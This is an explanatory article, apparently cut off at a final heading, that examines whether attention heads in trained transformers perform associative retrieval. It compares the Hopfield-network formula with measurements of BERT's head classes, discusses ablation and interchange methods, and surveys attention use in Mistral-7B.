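# Testing whether trained transformer heads behave like associative retrieval

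## What it means to say that an attention head retrieves

An attention head is a component of the transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models. For each word the network processes, a head compares that word's vector with the vectors of the other words in view, converts the comparisons into weights, and adds a weighted mix of information from those words to the current one. An associative memory returns a stored item when it receives part of the item or something linked with it. *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (Krotov, Hoover and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who sees a picture of a strawberry and recalls its smell and taste.

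*Hopfield Networks Is All You Need* (Ramsauer, Schäfl et al., 2020) showed that one step of attention has the same formula as one step of a modern Hopfield network, a mathematical model of associative memory. Researchers have since used this result to describe how language models recall facts and learn from examples in a prompt. Whether the heads of trained models actually look things up is a separate, empirical question. Answering it requires a definition of retrieval precise enough that a test could show a head does not retrieve.

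### Tokens, the residual stream and heads

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, its embedding. Each layer of the network then adds its output to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Attention layers alternate with feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, so information passes from one token to another only through attention.

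An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. A head multiplies each token's residual vector x by three learned matrices and so obtains three shorter vectors, the query W_Q x, the key W_K x and the value W_V x. The current token's query encodes what to look for, the keys are what the head matches it against, and the values are what the head passes on. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, define the result for all tokens at once as

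Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

where the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and d_k is the length of a query or key. Each entry of QKᵀ is the dot product of one query with one key. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each by their sum, which makes the weights positive and makes them add up to one. The division by √d_k keeps the scores in a workable range. If the components of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d_k, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that such large scores would leave the softmax with gradients too small to learn from. Their base model had a residual stream of 512 dimensions and eight heads per layer, each working in 64. In models that generate text from left to right, a mask sets the scores of later tokens to minus infinity, so that those tokens get no weight.

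A fourth matrix, W_O, carries the mixed values back into the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that the heads' contributions are added together, so one can study each head on its own. They also point out that the four matrices always act in two pairs. The product W_QᵀW_K, which they call the query-key circuit, determines the scores and therefore which tokens the head reads from. The product W_O W_V, which they call the output-value circuit, determines what reading a given token adds to the stream.

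One way to see the division is to run an attention-only model, record its attention weights, and run it again with those weights frozen. The output of the second run is a linear function of the input tokens, because all the selecting happened in the matching part.

Because of this split, once a head has put a certain weight on a token, what it writes depends only on that token and not on the query. If one head raises the probability of both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" by reading "keep" from the positions of "in" and "at", it must also raise the probability of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Elhage and colleagues found small models making mistakes of this kind. A lookup table has the same property, since it returns the same record for every query that matches that record.

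### The Hopfield network and its update

John Hopfield's 1982 network stores patterns of +1s and −1s as low points of an energy function. Starting from a damaged copy of a pattern, the network changes its state to lower the energy, and it settles at the original if it doesn't hold too many patterns. The thesis *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) gives the limit as about 0.14 random patterns per neuron. Modern Hopfield networks, also called dense associative memories, use steeper energy functions that separate the patterns better and greatly increase the capacity.

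Ramsauer and colleagues carried the idea over to continuous vectors. Let the columns of a matrix X be N stored patterns x₁ to x_N, and let ξ be the network's current state. Their energy is

E(ξ) = −(1/β) log Σᵢ exp(β xᵢᵀξ) + ½ ξᵀξ + constant

The logarithmic term goes down as the state lines up with a stored pattern, and the quadratic term stops the state from growing without limit. The positive number β, the inverse temperature, sets how heavily the best match outweighs the others. The gradient of this energy is ξ − X softmax(βXᵀξ), so a downhill step of size one lands exactly on

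ξ_new = X softmax(β Xᵀξ)

which is the update rule. Ramsauer and colleagues prove that repeating it takes the energy to its value at a stationary point, either a local minimum or a saddle.

In this theory the word "retrieve" has an exact meaning. Draw a sphere around each pattern so that no two spheres overlap. The network stores a pattern if its sphere contains a single fixed point, a state that the update leaves unchanged, and every starting state inside the sphere converges to it. The network retrieves the pattern if the update arrives within some chosen small distance of that fixed point. How well this works depends on the pattern's separation Δᵢ, which is its dot product with itself minus its largest dot product with any other pattern. After a single update the distance from the pattern is at most

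2(N − 1) M exp(−β(Δᵢ − 2rM))

where M is the length of the longest pattern and r is the larger of two distances, from the pattern to the starting state and from the pattern to its fixed point. The error shrinks exponentially as the separation grows. A poor cue has a large r, though, and eats into the separation.

Ramsauer and colleagues distinguish three kinds of fixed point:

- If no pattern stands apart from the others, the state goes to a point near the average of all of them, and the softmax weights are close to 1/N each.
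- If a few patterns resemble one another and lie far from the rest, the state settles near the average of that group. This is a metastable state.
- If a pattern lies far from all others, the state settles next to that single pattern.

Only a fixed point near a single pattern counts as recalling an item in the everyday sense. Whether such a point exists depends on β as much as on the patterns, since raising β can split a fixed point that averages a group of patterns into separate fixed points near each one.

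Ramsauer and colleagues derive attention from the Hopfield update by taking the keys as stored patterns and the query as the state, setting β to 1/√d_k, and multiplying the result by a matrix W_V. This gives the formula of Vaswani and colleagues, except that the values are the keys times W_V, so the output is a function of what the query matched. A transformer computes its values directly from the residual stream, and Ramsauer and colleagues simply note that W_V replaces the product W_K W_V.

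The replacement lets a head match on one property and return another that the key does not contain, which a table of arbitrary pairs requires. It also puts the output in a different space from the keys. A Hopfield network settles by using the output of each update as the input to the next, and the head can't do this when its output is in a different space.

### From scores to weights

A small example shows how one formula covers both averaging and lookup. Suppose a head attends to four tokens whose scores, after division by √d_k, are 2, 1, 0 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 1, which sum to 12.11, so the weights are about 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. The best match gets the largest weight, but nearly 40% of the total goes to the other three tokens.

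| Scores | Weights | What the head returns |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0, 0 | 0.61, 0.22, 0.08, 0.08 | a blend led by one token |
| 8, 4, 0, 0 (four times larger) | 0.98, 0.02, 0.00, 0.00 | almost exactly one value |
| 0.2, 0.1, 0, 0 (ten times smaller) | 0.28, 0.26, 0.23, 0.23 | close to a plain average |
| 5, 5, 0, 0 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.00, 0.00 | the midpoint of two values |

The top three rows rank the tokens identically and differ only in the scale of the scores. In the last row, two keys match equally well, so the head returns the midpoint of their values, which may not correspond to anything in the text. This is the one-step counterpart of a metastable state. A transformer's β is fixed, but multiplying W_Q by four has the same effect as multiplying β by four, so training can move a head anywhere in the range covered by the top three rows.

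What counts for lookup is therefore the separation gap: how far the score of the best key exceeds the score of its closest competitor. (Ramsauer and colleagues' Δᵢ compares stored patterns with one another. The gap here compares keys as one particular query scores them.) Suppose that the best of N keys leads by a gap g and that the other N − 1 keys all tie. The best key's weight is then

e^g / (e^g + N − 1)

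For this weight to reach 0.9, e^g must be at least 9(N − 1), so g must be at least ln(9(N − 1)). *Context-Gated Associative Retrieval* (Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues, 2026) proves the general version, in which a weight of 1 − ε requires a gap of (1/β) ln((1 − ε)(N − 1)/ε). For a given gap, the weight is lowest when all the competitors tie, so a smaller gap is enough if some of them score lower.

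The required gap is 3.3 with four tokens, about 8.4 with 512, and about 13.7 with 100,000. It grows only with the logarithm of the length, so a head can in principle pick one token out of a very long document. Vaswani and colleagues justified their scaling by assuming random independent components. Under that assumption, scaled scores have a standard deviation of 1, and a lead of more than eight standard deviations almost never occurs by chance. A head that puts 90% of its weight on one of 512 tokens has therefore learned to do so in training, but what it learned may have nothing to do with lookup. Many heads put most of their weight on the first token of the text regardless of content.

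### Why the shared formula settles nothing about trained heads

Every head in every transformer computes the attention formula, even in a network with random weights. If W_K is zero, all scores tie and the head returns the plain average of the values. If W_Q is very large, the head returns one value almost unchanged. The formula holds in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them. It shows that a head can act as a lookup, and the theorems add how large a gap this would take. Only measurement can show whether training produces such gaps. When Ramsauer and colleagues measured heads in the language model BERT, they found mostly averages over groups of tokens.

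The formulas also match less closely than the slogan "attention is a Hopfield network" suggests. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* notes that, unlike attention, a Hopfield network uses the same matrix for keys and values, and its query is a state that changes over time. A transformer also adds the head's output to the residual stream, whereas the Hopfield update replaces the old state. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) points out that self-attention corresponds to modern Hopfield networks only in the adiabatic limit.

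### Five claims that can fail separately

The statement that an attention head retrieves combines several claims, and evidence for one often does not support another.

1. The head concentrates its attention on one token or a few.
2. It selects the token by content and not by position.
3. What comes back is the matched token's value.
4. The model's output depends on what the head returns.
5. Repeated updates would settle on a stored pattern.

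Concentration is the easiest of these to measure, because the attention weights can be read directly, and a head that averages over tokens doesn't have it. The threshold for enough concentration is partly a matter of convention. Putting half the weight on one of 512 tokens takes a score gap of 6.2, and putting nine tenths there takes 8.4, but the theory gives no reason to treat either as the point where lookup begins.

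A head can put all its attention on one token because of that token's position, without matching its content. In their one-layer models, Elhage and colleagues found a few heads that attend mainly by position, including one that attends to either the current token or the previous one. Sinusoidal position signals make this easy to learn, because shifting by a fixed number of places rotates the signal, and the query-key circuit can apply that rotation whatever the words are. One might call this retrieval by address, as in a computer's memory, but it is not associative retrieval, which Krotov and colleagues define as content-addressable. Moving the sought item to another position and checking whether the attention weight follows it distinguishes the two.

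The claim about the returned value doesn't follow from the attention weights alone, because a token's contribution to the output also depends on the length of its value vector. In the example above, with weights of 0.61 and 0.22, the runner-up contributes more than the best match if its value vector is three times as long. If the best match's value vector is close to zero, the head can put nearly all its weight on that token and still return almost nothing from it.

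A subtler problem in deep networks is that the value at the matched position may describe a different word, because by the middle layers the residual stream at one token also holds information that earlier heads copied there from other tokens. The clearest evidence that heads simply return the token they attend to comes from a very small model, a one-layer transformer. Elhage and colleagues judged that 10 of its 12 heads were copying, meaning that attending to a token makes the same token more likely to come next. They based this on the mostly positive eigenvalues of the heads' output-value circuits, which they call strong evidence but not proof.

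To say that a model depends on a head is to make a claim about the whole model. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) studies a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. On a multiplication dataset, two heads in the first layer had equally concentrated attention, each with an entropy of 0.22, but removing one did a lot of damage and removing the other did almost none. The attention patterns alone would not have shown which head the model depended on. Damage is stronger evidence than its absence, because a head whose removal changes nothing may be doing a real lookup that a second head duplicates.

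An attention head can retrieve without settling on a stored pattern, which is a requirement the Hopfield theory adds to the ordinary notion of lookup. A printed dictionary, for example, supports retrieval without any dynamics. An associative memory corrects errors by lowering an energy until it reaches a stable state, taking as many steps as the cue requires, whereas a ten-layer transformer gives its answer after ten steps, as Krotov and colleagues stress. They describe a variant, the Energy Transformer, that does descend an energy, but its designers had to drop the separate value matrix to achieve this. For ordinary attention, the closest match to the theory comes from an artificial task. *In-context denoising with one-layer transformers* (2025) shows that a one-layer model trained to clean up noisy vectors takes a single gradient step on a Hopfield-type energy.

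### Removing and swapping parts of a head

Attention weights are evidence of how concentrated a head's attention is and, with well-chosen inputs, of whether it matches by content. To learn what the model does with a head's output, researchers have to interfere with it, mainly through ablation or interchange interventions. Ablation removes a component's output, or replaces it with an average, to see what the model loses. An interchange intervention replaces an internal vector in one run with the corresponding vector from a run on a different input. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines this formally as running the model on a base input while setting chosen variables to the values they would have had on a source input. Researchers with a hypothesis about the network's algorithm can make the same swap in that algorithm and measure how often the two outputs agree, a proportion called the interchange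 intervention accuracy.

Different forms of ablation can give different results. Zero ablation sets the head's output to zero, while mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over a dataset. The review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) explains that using the average reduces the risk of feeding later layers a vector unlike any they normally receive. Results also depend on the metric and on the data used to compute the average, as *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) points out.

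An ablation can fail to isolate a head if the code zeroes the wrong activations. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared two ways of zeroing a head on a copying task. One zeroed the head before the layer's output matrix mixes the heads together. The other zeroed the same channels after the mixing, when they no longer belong to any one head. The two methods' estimates of the heads' effects had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads had no heads in common. The paper also recommends a metric that isn't saturated and a comparison with random heads on data not used to choose the heads being tested. Without these details, an ablation result is hard to interpret, whether it is positive or negative.

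Interchange interventions test for lookup better than ablation does because they can separate finding the matching key from returning its value, whereas ablation removes the match and the value together. A key swap replaces a token's key and leaves its value alone. If the head performs lookup, its attention weight should move to the position that now has the matching key, and the output should change to the value at that position. A value swap replaces the value and leaves the key alone. The head's attention weights should then stay the same, and the output should change to the new value. A head that attends by position would fail the key swap test because its attention weight would not move.

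Swaps need their own controls. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested heads in three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In one of them, Qwen, ablating five heads lowered the log-probability of correct answers to clock-time problems by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 for other kinds of problem. Restoring the leading head's normal output over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. Quirke then moved that head's output from an addition problem into a subtraction problem, and the log-probability of the addition problem's answer rose by 1.209, as one would expect if the head carried the instruction to add. But a control swap between two problems that called for the same operation raised it by 1.338. The head had carried over the general context of the source prompt, and without the control, the first swap would have seemed to prove that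 it carried the operation.

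## Counting how many tokens each BERT head reads

Besides comparing formulas, Ramsauer and colleagues measured how widely attention is spread in the heads of a trained BERT, a model Google released in 2018. Later claims about heads as associative memories started from these results. BERT is trained to fill in words masked out of a text, so its heads can attend to tokens on both sides of the current one. Its input also contains special tokens, with a marker at the start and a separator at the end of each part of the text. The base version has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 in all.

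### The count and the four classes

For each token a head processes, Ramsauer and colleagues found k, the smallest number of attention weights that add up to at least 0.90. In the earlier four-token example, the weights 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08 give k = 3, because the top two add up to only 0.83. Multiplying the scores by four lowers k to 1, and dividing them by ten raises it to 4.

They collected k for every token across many sequences and took the median for each head. They compared this median with N, the number of tokens in the input, and sorted the heads into four operating classes.

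| Class | Median k | For N = 512 | For N = 128 | Where it is common in BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | above N/2 | more than 256 | more than 64 | first layer |
| II | above N/8, up to N/2 | 65 to 256 | 17 to 64 | layers 3 to 5 |
| III | above N/32, up to N/8 | 17 to 64 | 5 to 16 | last layers |
| IV | up to N/32 | 16 or fewer | 4 or fewer | layers 6 to 8 |

"Hopfield Networks is All You Need" interprets class I as either a fixed point near the average of all the patterns or a very large metastable state. Classes II and III are large and medium metastable states, respectively. Class IV includes both small metastable states and fixed points close to a single pattern, so only part of it corresponds to recalling one item. Class IV heads are most common in the middle of the network.

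The layer-by-layer results come from one model, bert-base-cased. For other models, Ramsauer and colleagues refer to an appendix section, but that section describes a training run.

*What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) had earlier found the same broad averaging with a different measure, the entropy of each head's attention, which is high when the weights are spread out. The heads with very broad attention were mostly in the lower layers and typically put at most 10% of their weight on any one word. Such a head outputs roughly an unordered mixture of all the words in the passage.

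Ramsauer and colleagues also guessed that simple averaging could replace the class I heads, and that the class III heads in the last layers collect the information the task requires. They suggested that anyone trying to improve BERT should start with these class III heads. The count can't test whether the heads collect that information, since it measures how many tokens a head reads, not what the head takes from them.

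### How the classes develop during training

To see when heads settle into these classes, Ramsauer and colleagues trained a small BERT from scratch on English Wikipedia and a collection of books. The model had 12 layers with four heads each. Its inputs were 128 tokens long, so they divided the class boundaries by four. Training ran for 1.45 million steps and took about four days on one graphics processor.

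The heads started out averaging. Between about step 9,000 and step 10,000, many heads in the middle layers switched to class IV as the model's loss dropped sharply for the second time. The attention of the class IV heads hardly changed for the rest of training.

The timing suggests that the switch helped the model, but every other weight in the network was also changing during those steps. Ramsauer and colleagues asked whether the switch was functionally important or an artefact that might even do harm. They had reason to worry because a softmax with nearly all its weight on one token passes back almost no learning signal.

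They tracked the Jacobian of the softmax, a matrix that gives the change in each attention weight when each score changes slightly. Leaving aside the factor β, its diagonal entries are pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and its other entries are −pᵢpⱼ, where p₁ to p_N are the attention weights. If one weight equals 1, every entry is zero. The overall size of the matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is 0.5 when two tokens share the weight equally, about 0.09 when 128 tokens do, and 0.02 when one token has 0.99 and another has 0.01.

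A class IV head might therefore stay the same during training because it has learned a useful pattern, or because it can no longer learn a better one. To tell which, one would have to remove such heads, or reset them partway through training, and measure how the loss changes.

*Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) presents a theory in which a head changes just as abruptly. Its mathematical model of a head that learns to copy has two solutions, and which one is better switches suddenly once the training data exceeds a critical amount. The threshold is in the amount of data, not the number of training steps, so the theory makes a sudden switch in BERT less surprising but doesn't explain it.

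### Replacing averaging heads with Gaussian kernels

If a head averages over most of the text whatever the text contains, computing queries and keys for it seems wasteful. Ramsauer and colleagues proposed a replacement whose weights depend only on position. It spaces the N positions evenly from −1 to 1 and calls them s₁ to s_N. The weight that token i gives to position j is then

A_ij = (1/zᵢ) exp(−½ ((s_j − μᵢ)/σᵢ)²)

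where zᵢ makes the weights add up to one. This is a bell curve with its centre at μᵢ and width σᵢ. Training sets both numbers for each position, and they then stay the same for every text. The widths start between 0.75 and 1.25, which is broad on a scale of length 2. With any starting values in the proposed range, a head reading 512 tokens needs more than 300 of them to reach 0.90, so it begins in class I.

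In base-sized BERT, a head's query and key matrices hold 2 × 768 × 64 = 98,304 parameters, whereas a Gaussian head for 512 tokens replaces them with 2 × 512 = 1,024. Ramsauer and colleagues give the ratio as 95.5, although it is 96 by these figures. The ratio excludes the value and output matrices, which hold another 98,304 parameters and which the Gaussian head still needs. With those included, the Gaussian head is about half as large as the original.

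They reported no performance results for a model with Gaussian heads, so the proposal is based only on the count. Two other studies tested related changes.

Ramsauer and colleagues cite Toneva and Wehbe's *Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines) with natural language-processing (in the brain)* (2019) as agreeing with their finding about the lower layers. Toneva and Wehbe used BERT to predict the brain activity of people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter*. They made the attention uniform in one layer at a time by setting its query and key matrices to zero. They also replaced the value matrix with the identity, so the change affected more than the attention weights. Predictions from the first six layers improved for contexts of up to 25 words.

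They then gave the altered models 13 grammar tests, most of them on subject-verb agreement. With uniform attention in layer 1, the scores ranged from 0.03 below the original model's to 0.04 above. This fits the idea that first-layer heads mostly average. But with uniform attention in layer 6, the altered model scored higher than the original on seven tests, the same on two and lower on four. Layer 6 is one of the layers where Ramsauer and colleagues found many class IV heads. If those heads were looking up words that BERT needed for these tests, replacing their attention with a plain average should have lowered the scores more. The tests cover only a narrow part of grammar, though, and the other 11 layers may have made up for the change.

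In the second study, *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* (2022), Hassid, Peng and colleagues replaced attention in a way closer to the Gaussian proposal. They averaged each head's attention weights over many texts and used that average for every input. A head with constant weights can't match content because it reads the same positions whatever the words are. They tried this on BERT and two of its successors, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, each in two sizes. They froze the models, trained a small classifier on top and measured performance on six tasks, including recognising names and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

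With every head's attention held constant, performance fell by 8% on average and by no more than 20%. With half of the heads held constant, it barely fell in almost all cases and sometimes rose. At least half the heads in these models therefore didn't need to match content for these tasks. Hassid and colleagues chose which heads to replace by training a weight for each head that mixed its normal attention with the constant version. Because they didn't select heads by breadth of attention, the result doesn't show that the class I heads are the ones that can be replaced.

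The shape of the constant pattern mattered a great deal. On recognising names, the base-sized RoBERTa scored 0.92 with normal attention, 0.89 with each head's own average pattern, 0.77 with a generic pattern in which weight falls off with distance, and 0.57 with the heads removed. Training the generic pattern along with the classifier raised its score only to 0.78. On judging whether sentences are grammatical, the model scored 0.47 with normal attention, 0.31 with the average patterns and 0.08 with the generic one. A smooth function of position is thus a poor substitute for many trained heads, even when a constant pattern would be adequate.

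These figures don't refute the Gaussian proposal, because it involves training the whole network with such heads from the start, which lets the other parts adapt. Hassid and colleagues note that other groups have trained competitive language models with fixed attention matrices. They also found reasons not to dismiss content matching. Models that performed better to begin with lost more when all their attention became constant, and the losses were greater on masked-word prediction, the task these models were originally trained for. Hassid and colleagues attribute the greater losses to the models being specialised in that task, because ELECTRA, which was trained on a different task, lost less.

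### Small counts without lookup

The count measures only how concentrated a head's attention is, and does so loosely. In a 512-token input, class IV allows a count of 16, so a head that gives 16 tokens equal weights of 5.7% each and divides the remainder among the rest qualifies. But its separation gap is zero, because 15 other keys score as high as the best one, and its output is mostly an average of 16 values.

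The opposite error is also possible. Suppose a head puts 60% of its weight on one token and spreads the other 40% evenly over the remaining 511. The top token's weight is more than 700 times that of any other token, and its score is 6.6 higher. But reaching a total weight of 0.90 takes another 384 tokens, so k = 385 and the head falls in class I. Reporting the largest weight alongside k would reveal both errors.

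Another problem is that the class boundaries are fractions of N. A head that always reads exactly five tokens is in class III when the text has 128 tokens and in class IV when it has 512. Nothing in the Hopfield theory justifies this change, because the size of a metastable state is a number of patterns, not a fraction of them.

A head can concentrate its attention on one token without matching content. Clark and colleagues ran BERT on 1,000 Wikipedia passages and found four heads that put more than half of their attention, on average, on the previous token, and five that did the same with the next token. A head that put 90% of its weight on the previous token every time would have k = 1, the lowest possible value, without comparing any words. A Gaussian head could reproduce this pattern with a narrow bell curve centered one position back. The argument for replacing class I heads with a function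 of position therefore applies equally to some class IV heads.

Separators raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. In layers 6 to 10, Clark and colleagues found that more than half of attention went to separator tokens. If attention were spread evenly over a 128-token passage, two separators would get about 1/64 of it. These layers include the three in which Ramsauer and colleagues found class IV heads most common. If a head puts over 90% of its weight on a passage's two separators, k is at most 2. The two studies didn't compare their heads one by one, so they don't show how many class IV heads owe their label to separators, but the overlap in layers suggests that many do.

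A head that attends mostly to a separator seems to retrieve little. Clark and colleagues measured how much the model's loss would change if attention to separators changed slightly, and found very little effect from layer 5 onwards. They suggested that heads attend to separators when their usual function doesn't apply, a pattern that later research on attention sinks examined in other models. The review *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) describes a related correction, which reduces the share of special tokens by multiplying each attention weight by the length of the vector it applies to. Applying the 0.90 count to these products would better measure how many tokens contribute to a head's output.

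Some BERT heads appear to select by content. Clark and colleagues took the word that each head attended to most, excluding special tokens, and measured how often it stood in a given grammatical relation to the current word. They compared this with always choosing the word at the best fixed distance. One head in layer 8 linked direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, against 40.0% for the fixed distance. Another linked particles, such as "up" in "give up", to their verbs with 99.1% accuracy, but always choosing the word to the left gets 91.4%. For nouns that modify other nouns, the best head scored 70.4% and the fixed distance 70.2%.

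The most memory-like result came from a head in layer 5. When an expression referred to a person or thing mentioned earlier in the text, this head gave the most attention to an earlier mention of it 65% of the time. Choosing the nearest mention with the same main word succeeded 52% of the time, and choosing the nearest mention of any kind, 27%. The head's advantage over word matching was larger for common nouns, at 58% against 40%, and Clark and colleagues suggested that the head may match synonyms. This is good evidence that the head selects by content, but it doesn't show what the head returns or whether BERT uses it.

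The median can also miss differences in what a head does for different tokens. In the direct-object head, words other than nouns mostly attend to the separator. If the head concentrates its attention whether it attends to a verb or the separator, k is small throughout and the head falls in class IV, even though it finds a verb for only a minority of tokens. In a head that averages for 60% of tokens and picks out a single match for the other 40%, the median reflects only the averaging. Ramsauer and colleagues plotted the full distribution of k for each head, which can reveal a mixture of broad and narrow attention but not a switch between two kinds of narrow attention. The class label leaves out the information in these plots about mixtures.

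*The heads hypothesis* (2021) avoids some of these problems by sorting BERT's heads by the tokens they read. It defines a set of tokens for each role: tokens within two places of the current token for a local head, tokens linked to it grammatically for a syntactic head, and the special tokens for a delimiter head. In a 512-token text, a head that read only the five local tokens would fall in class IV, and so would one that read only a separator or only a verb. Of these three, only the head that finds the verb would be a candidate for associative retrieval.

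Finally, calling k the size of a metastable state assumes more than Ramsauer and colleagues measured, because k describes the weights in a single step, while a metastable state depends on repeated updates. For example, a network could store two patterns, +1 and −1, with β = 2, and start from a state of 0.1. The first step gives weights of 0.60 and 0.40, so k = 2. Repeating the update takes the state to about 0.96, where the weights are 0.98 and 0.02 and k = 1. The first count suggests a blend of two patterns, but the network eventually recalls only one. A transformer head normally takes only the first step, and *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (2026) cautions that the head's output isn't automatically a fixed point of the energy.

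Burns (2024), in *Semantically-correlated memories in a dense associative model*, restated the count more cautiously. A head with a small median count has "point-like" attraction, and one with a relatively large median has "metastable-like" attraction. Burns calls this classification crude and sets no boundary between the two types. Burns also warns that it is misleading to think of input tokens as memories, and prefers to call them dynamical attractors. Burns recommends studying the whole distribution of counts for signs of structure among the tokens, but reports no new measurements of trained heads.

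## What heads in GPT-style models spend their attention on

BERT's heads can attend to a whole passage. GPT-style models are decoders, which generate text from left to right, so a causal mask hides later tokens from their heads. The number of keys a head can attend to therefore grows with position, from ten at the tenth token to 2,000 at the two-thousandth.

The cut-offs that Ramsauer and colleagues used for BERT therefore don't carry over to GPT-style models. In a 512-token text, a decoder head that spreads its attention evenly over all visible tokens needs 90% of them to reach a total weight of 0.90. Half of its queries can attend to 256 tokens or fewer, so its median count is about 231, which puts it in class II. No head can average more broadly than this, so class I is always empty. Dividing each count by the number of visible tokens would instead make class IV unreachable for the first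 31 tokens, because it would require a count below one.

A match also gets a smaller share of the attention as the context grows. If the best key scores 5 higher than every other key, it gets 94% of the weight among ten tokens but only 7% among 2,000.

The first token often receives a very large share of attention. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) cites a measurement of almost 80% for the largest Llama-3 model, which has 405 billion parameters. Every position can attend to the first token, and later text cannot change its vector.

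### A census of Mistral-7B

Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, surveyed all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B, an open model from 2023, before editing the keys and values it stores. The survey covers 102,400 query tokens in 100 windows of 2,048 tokens each, taken from four novels.

Oskin first set aside the sinks, which were the beginning-of-sequence token, the first 64 positions of each window, newlines, and any token that received more than 5% of the window's attention. Together they received 60% of all attention. Their share was 84% in layer 2 and 35 to 39% in layers 0 and 13. But the median head put at least 90% of its attention on sinks for only 3.8% of query tokens.

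Oskin sorted the remaining 40% into twelve operations, according to where the attended token stood relative to the query token.

| Attended token | Share of non-sink attention |
|---|---|
| The query token itself | 7.2% |
| The previous token | 8.1% |
| 2 to 8 tokens back | 18.1% |
| 9 to 16 tokens back | 6.4% |
| 17 to 64 tokens back | 12.7% |
| A content word 65 or more tokens back | 18.4% |
| The token after the last occurrence of the current token (the classic induction target) | 1.7% |
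| The same, but matching a middle-layer vector instead of the word | 1.7% |
| An earlier occurrence of the current token, or the token before it | 2.5% |
| The start of a sentence or paragraph | 2.5% |
| A number or formatting token | 3.2% |
| The matching quotation mark or bracket | 0.1% |
| None of the twelve (function words and punctuation 65 or more tokens back) | 17.3% |

About half of the non-sink attention stayed within 64 tokens, and this hardly changed with depth. The share was 48 to 57% in every group of layers, and distant content words received 18 to 19%. This is consistent with the differences between BERT's layers, because two layers can attend over the same distances while one concentrates on fewer tokens.

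Oskin also measured how specialised each head was by the share of its non-sink attention that went to its largest operation. One head was near-pure, 18 were mixed and 1,005 were diffuse. In the median head, the largest operation received 23% of that attention.

Those counts depend heavily on the categories. A head whose weights fall off smoothly over the last 64 tokens performs one simple operation, but its attention is spread across five categories. When Oskin merged the operations into four families, 191 heads counted as near-pure local readers, 159 mixed two families, and 674 mixed local reading with distant content and function words. Treating distant function words as a separate operation, without merging anything, raised the number of mixed heads from 18 to 91.

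### How much of this attention could be lookup

Attention to distant content words was the largest operation for 490 of the 1,024 heads. This category looks like the best candidate for lookup, but it is also by far the widest. For a query at position 1,500, excluding the first 64 positions, only 65 tokens count as near and about 1,370 as distant. A head that spread its attention evenly over these near and distant tokens would put about 95% of it on the distant ones. Its largest operation would probably be attention to distant content words, even without any matching.

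Lookup accounts for 24% of non-sink attention, or about 10% of all attention, under a generous estimate that includes all attention on distant content words, induction and copy targets, and matching quotation marks and brackets. Under a strict estimate that includes only induction and copy targets, it accounts for 6% of non-sink attention and 2% of all attention.

Even the strict estimate includes attention unrelated to matching. Oskin computed the ratio of the attention on each key to the head's average at the same distance. The ratio was 1.7 for a key that followed a one-token match, so more than half of that key's attention would probably have gone there anyway. For a two-token match, the ratio was 3.8. In 107 heads, the ratio was at least 3 for a one-token match, and in 101 of these it grew by at least half for longer matches. About a tenth of the heads therefore respond strongly to repeated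 text in ordinary prose.

The generous estimate could also be too low. Some lookups attend to nearby words, as when one of BERT's heads links an object to its verb. Others may attend to tokens that Oskin excluded as sinks, such as a character's name in the first 64 positions.

A share of attention is not a share of influence, either, because a token's contribution also depends on its value vector, as *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) pointed out. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, built a measure of each token's contribution that takes this into account:

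c_ij = α_ij × (‖v_j‖ / ‖o_i‖) × cos(o_i, v_j)

Here α_ij is the attention weight that the query at position i puts on token j, o_i is the output of the whole attention layer, and v_j is the token's value after the head's output matrix. The cosine is positive if v_j points the same way as o_i and negative if it points the opposite way. In Llama-3.1-8B, the attention weight alone explained 5.5% of the variance in these contributions. With the first token excluded, it explained 45%, and the weight multiplied by the cosine explained 83%. Removing the tokens with the largest contributions hurt the model's predictions more than removing the tokens with the most attention.

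Sinks account for much of the mismatch. In *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) found that the first token's value vector was typically 3 to 10 times shorter than an ordinary token's in five models, including Mistral-7B. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports a similar pattern in several vision-language models. Sinks received 29 to 77% of the attention within the image but contributed only 3 to 16% of the output vector's length.

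If every sink in Oskin's census had a value vector a fifth as long as those of other tokens, then, ignoring the vectors' directions, sinks would supply 23% of the heads' weighted sums, and the generous estimate for lookup would rise from 10% to 19%. The true correction is probably smaller, because Oskin's sinks include many newlines and early words, whose value vectors may have ordinary length.

Attention outside the sinks can be just as poor a guide to how much a head helps prediction. Oskin tested whether a simple forecast of the model's next token improved when it copied from the positions that heads attend to. The gain was at most 0.14 percentage points for the heads that attended most to distant function words, although such words took 17% of non-sink attention. It was about 1.6 points for 16 copy heads that attend to distant positions. Oskin didn't ablate any heads, so we can't tell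 from this study how much the model depends on either group.

### Heads with a single label

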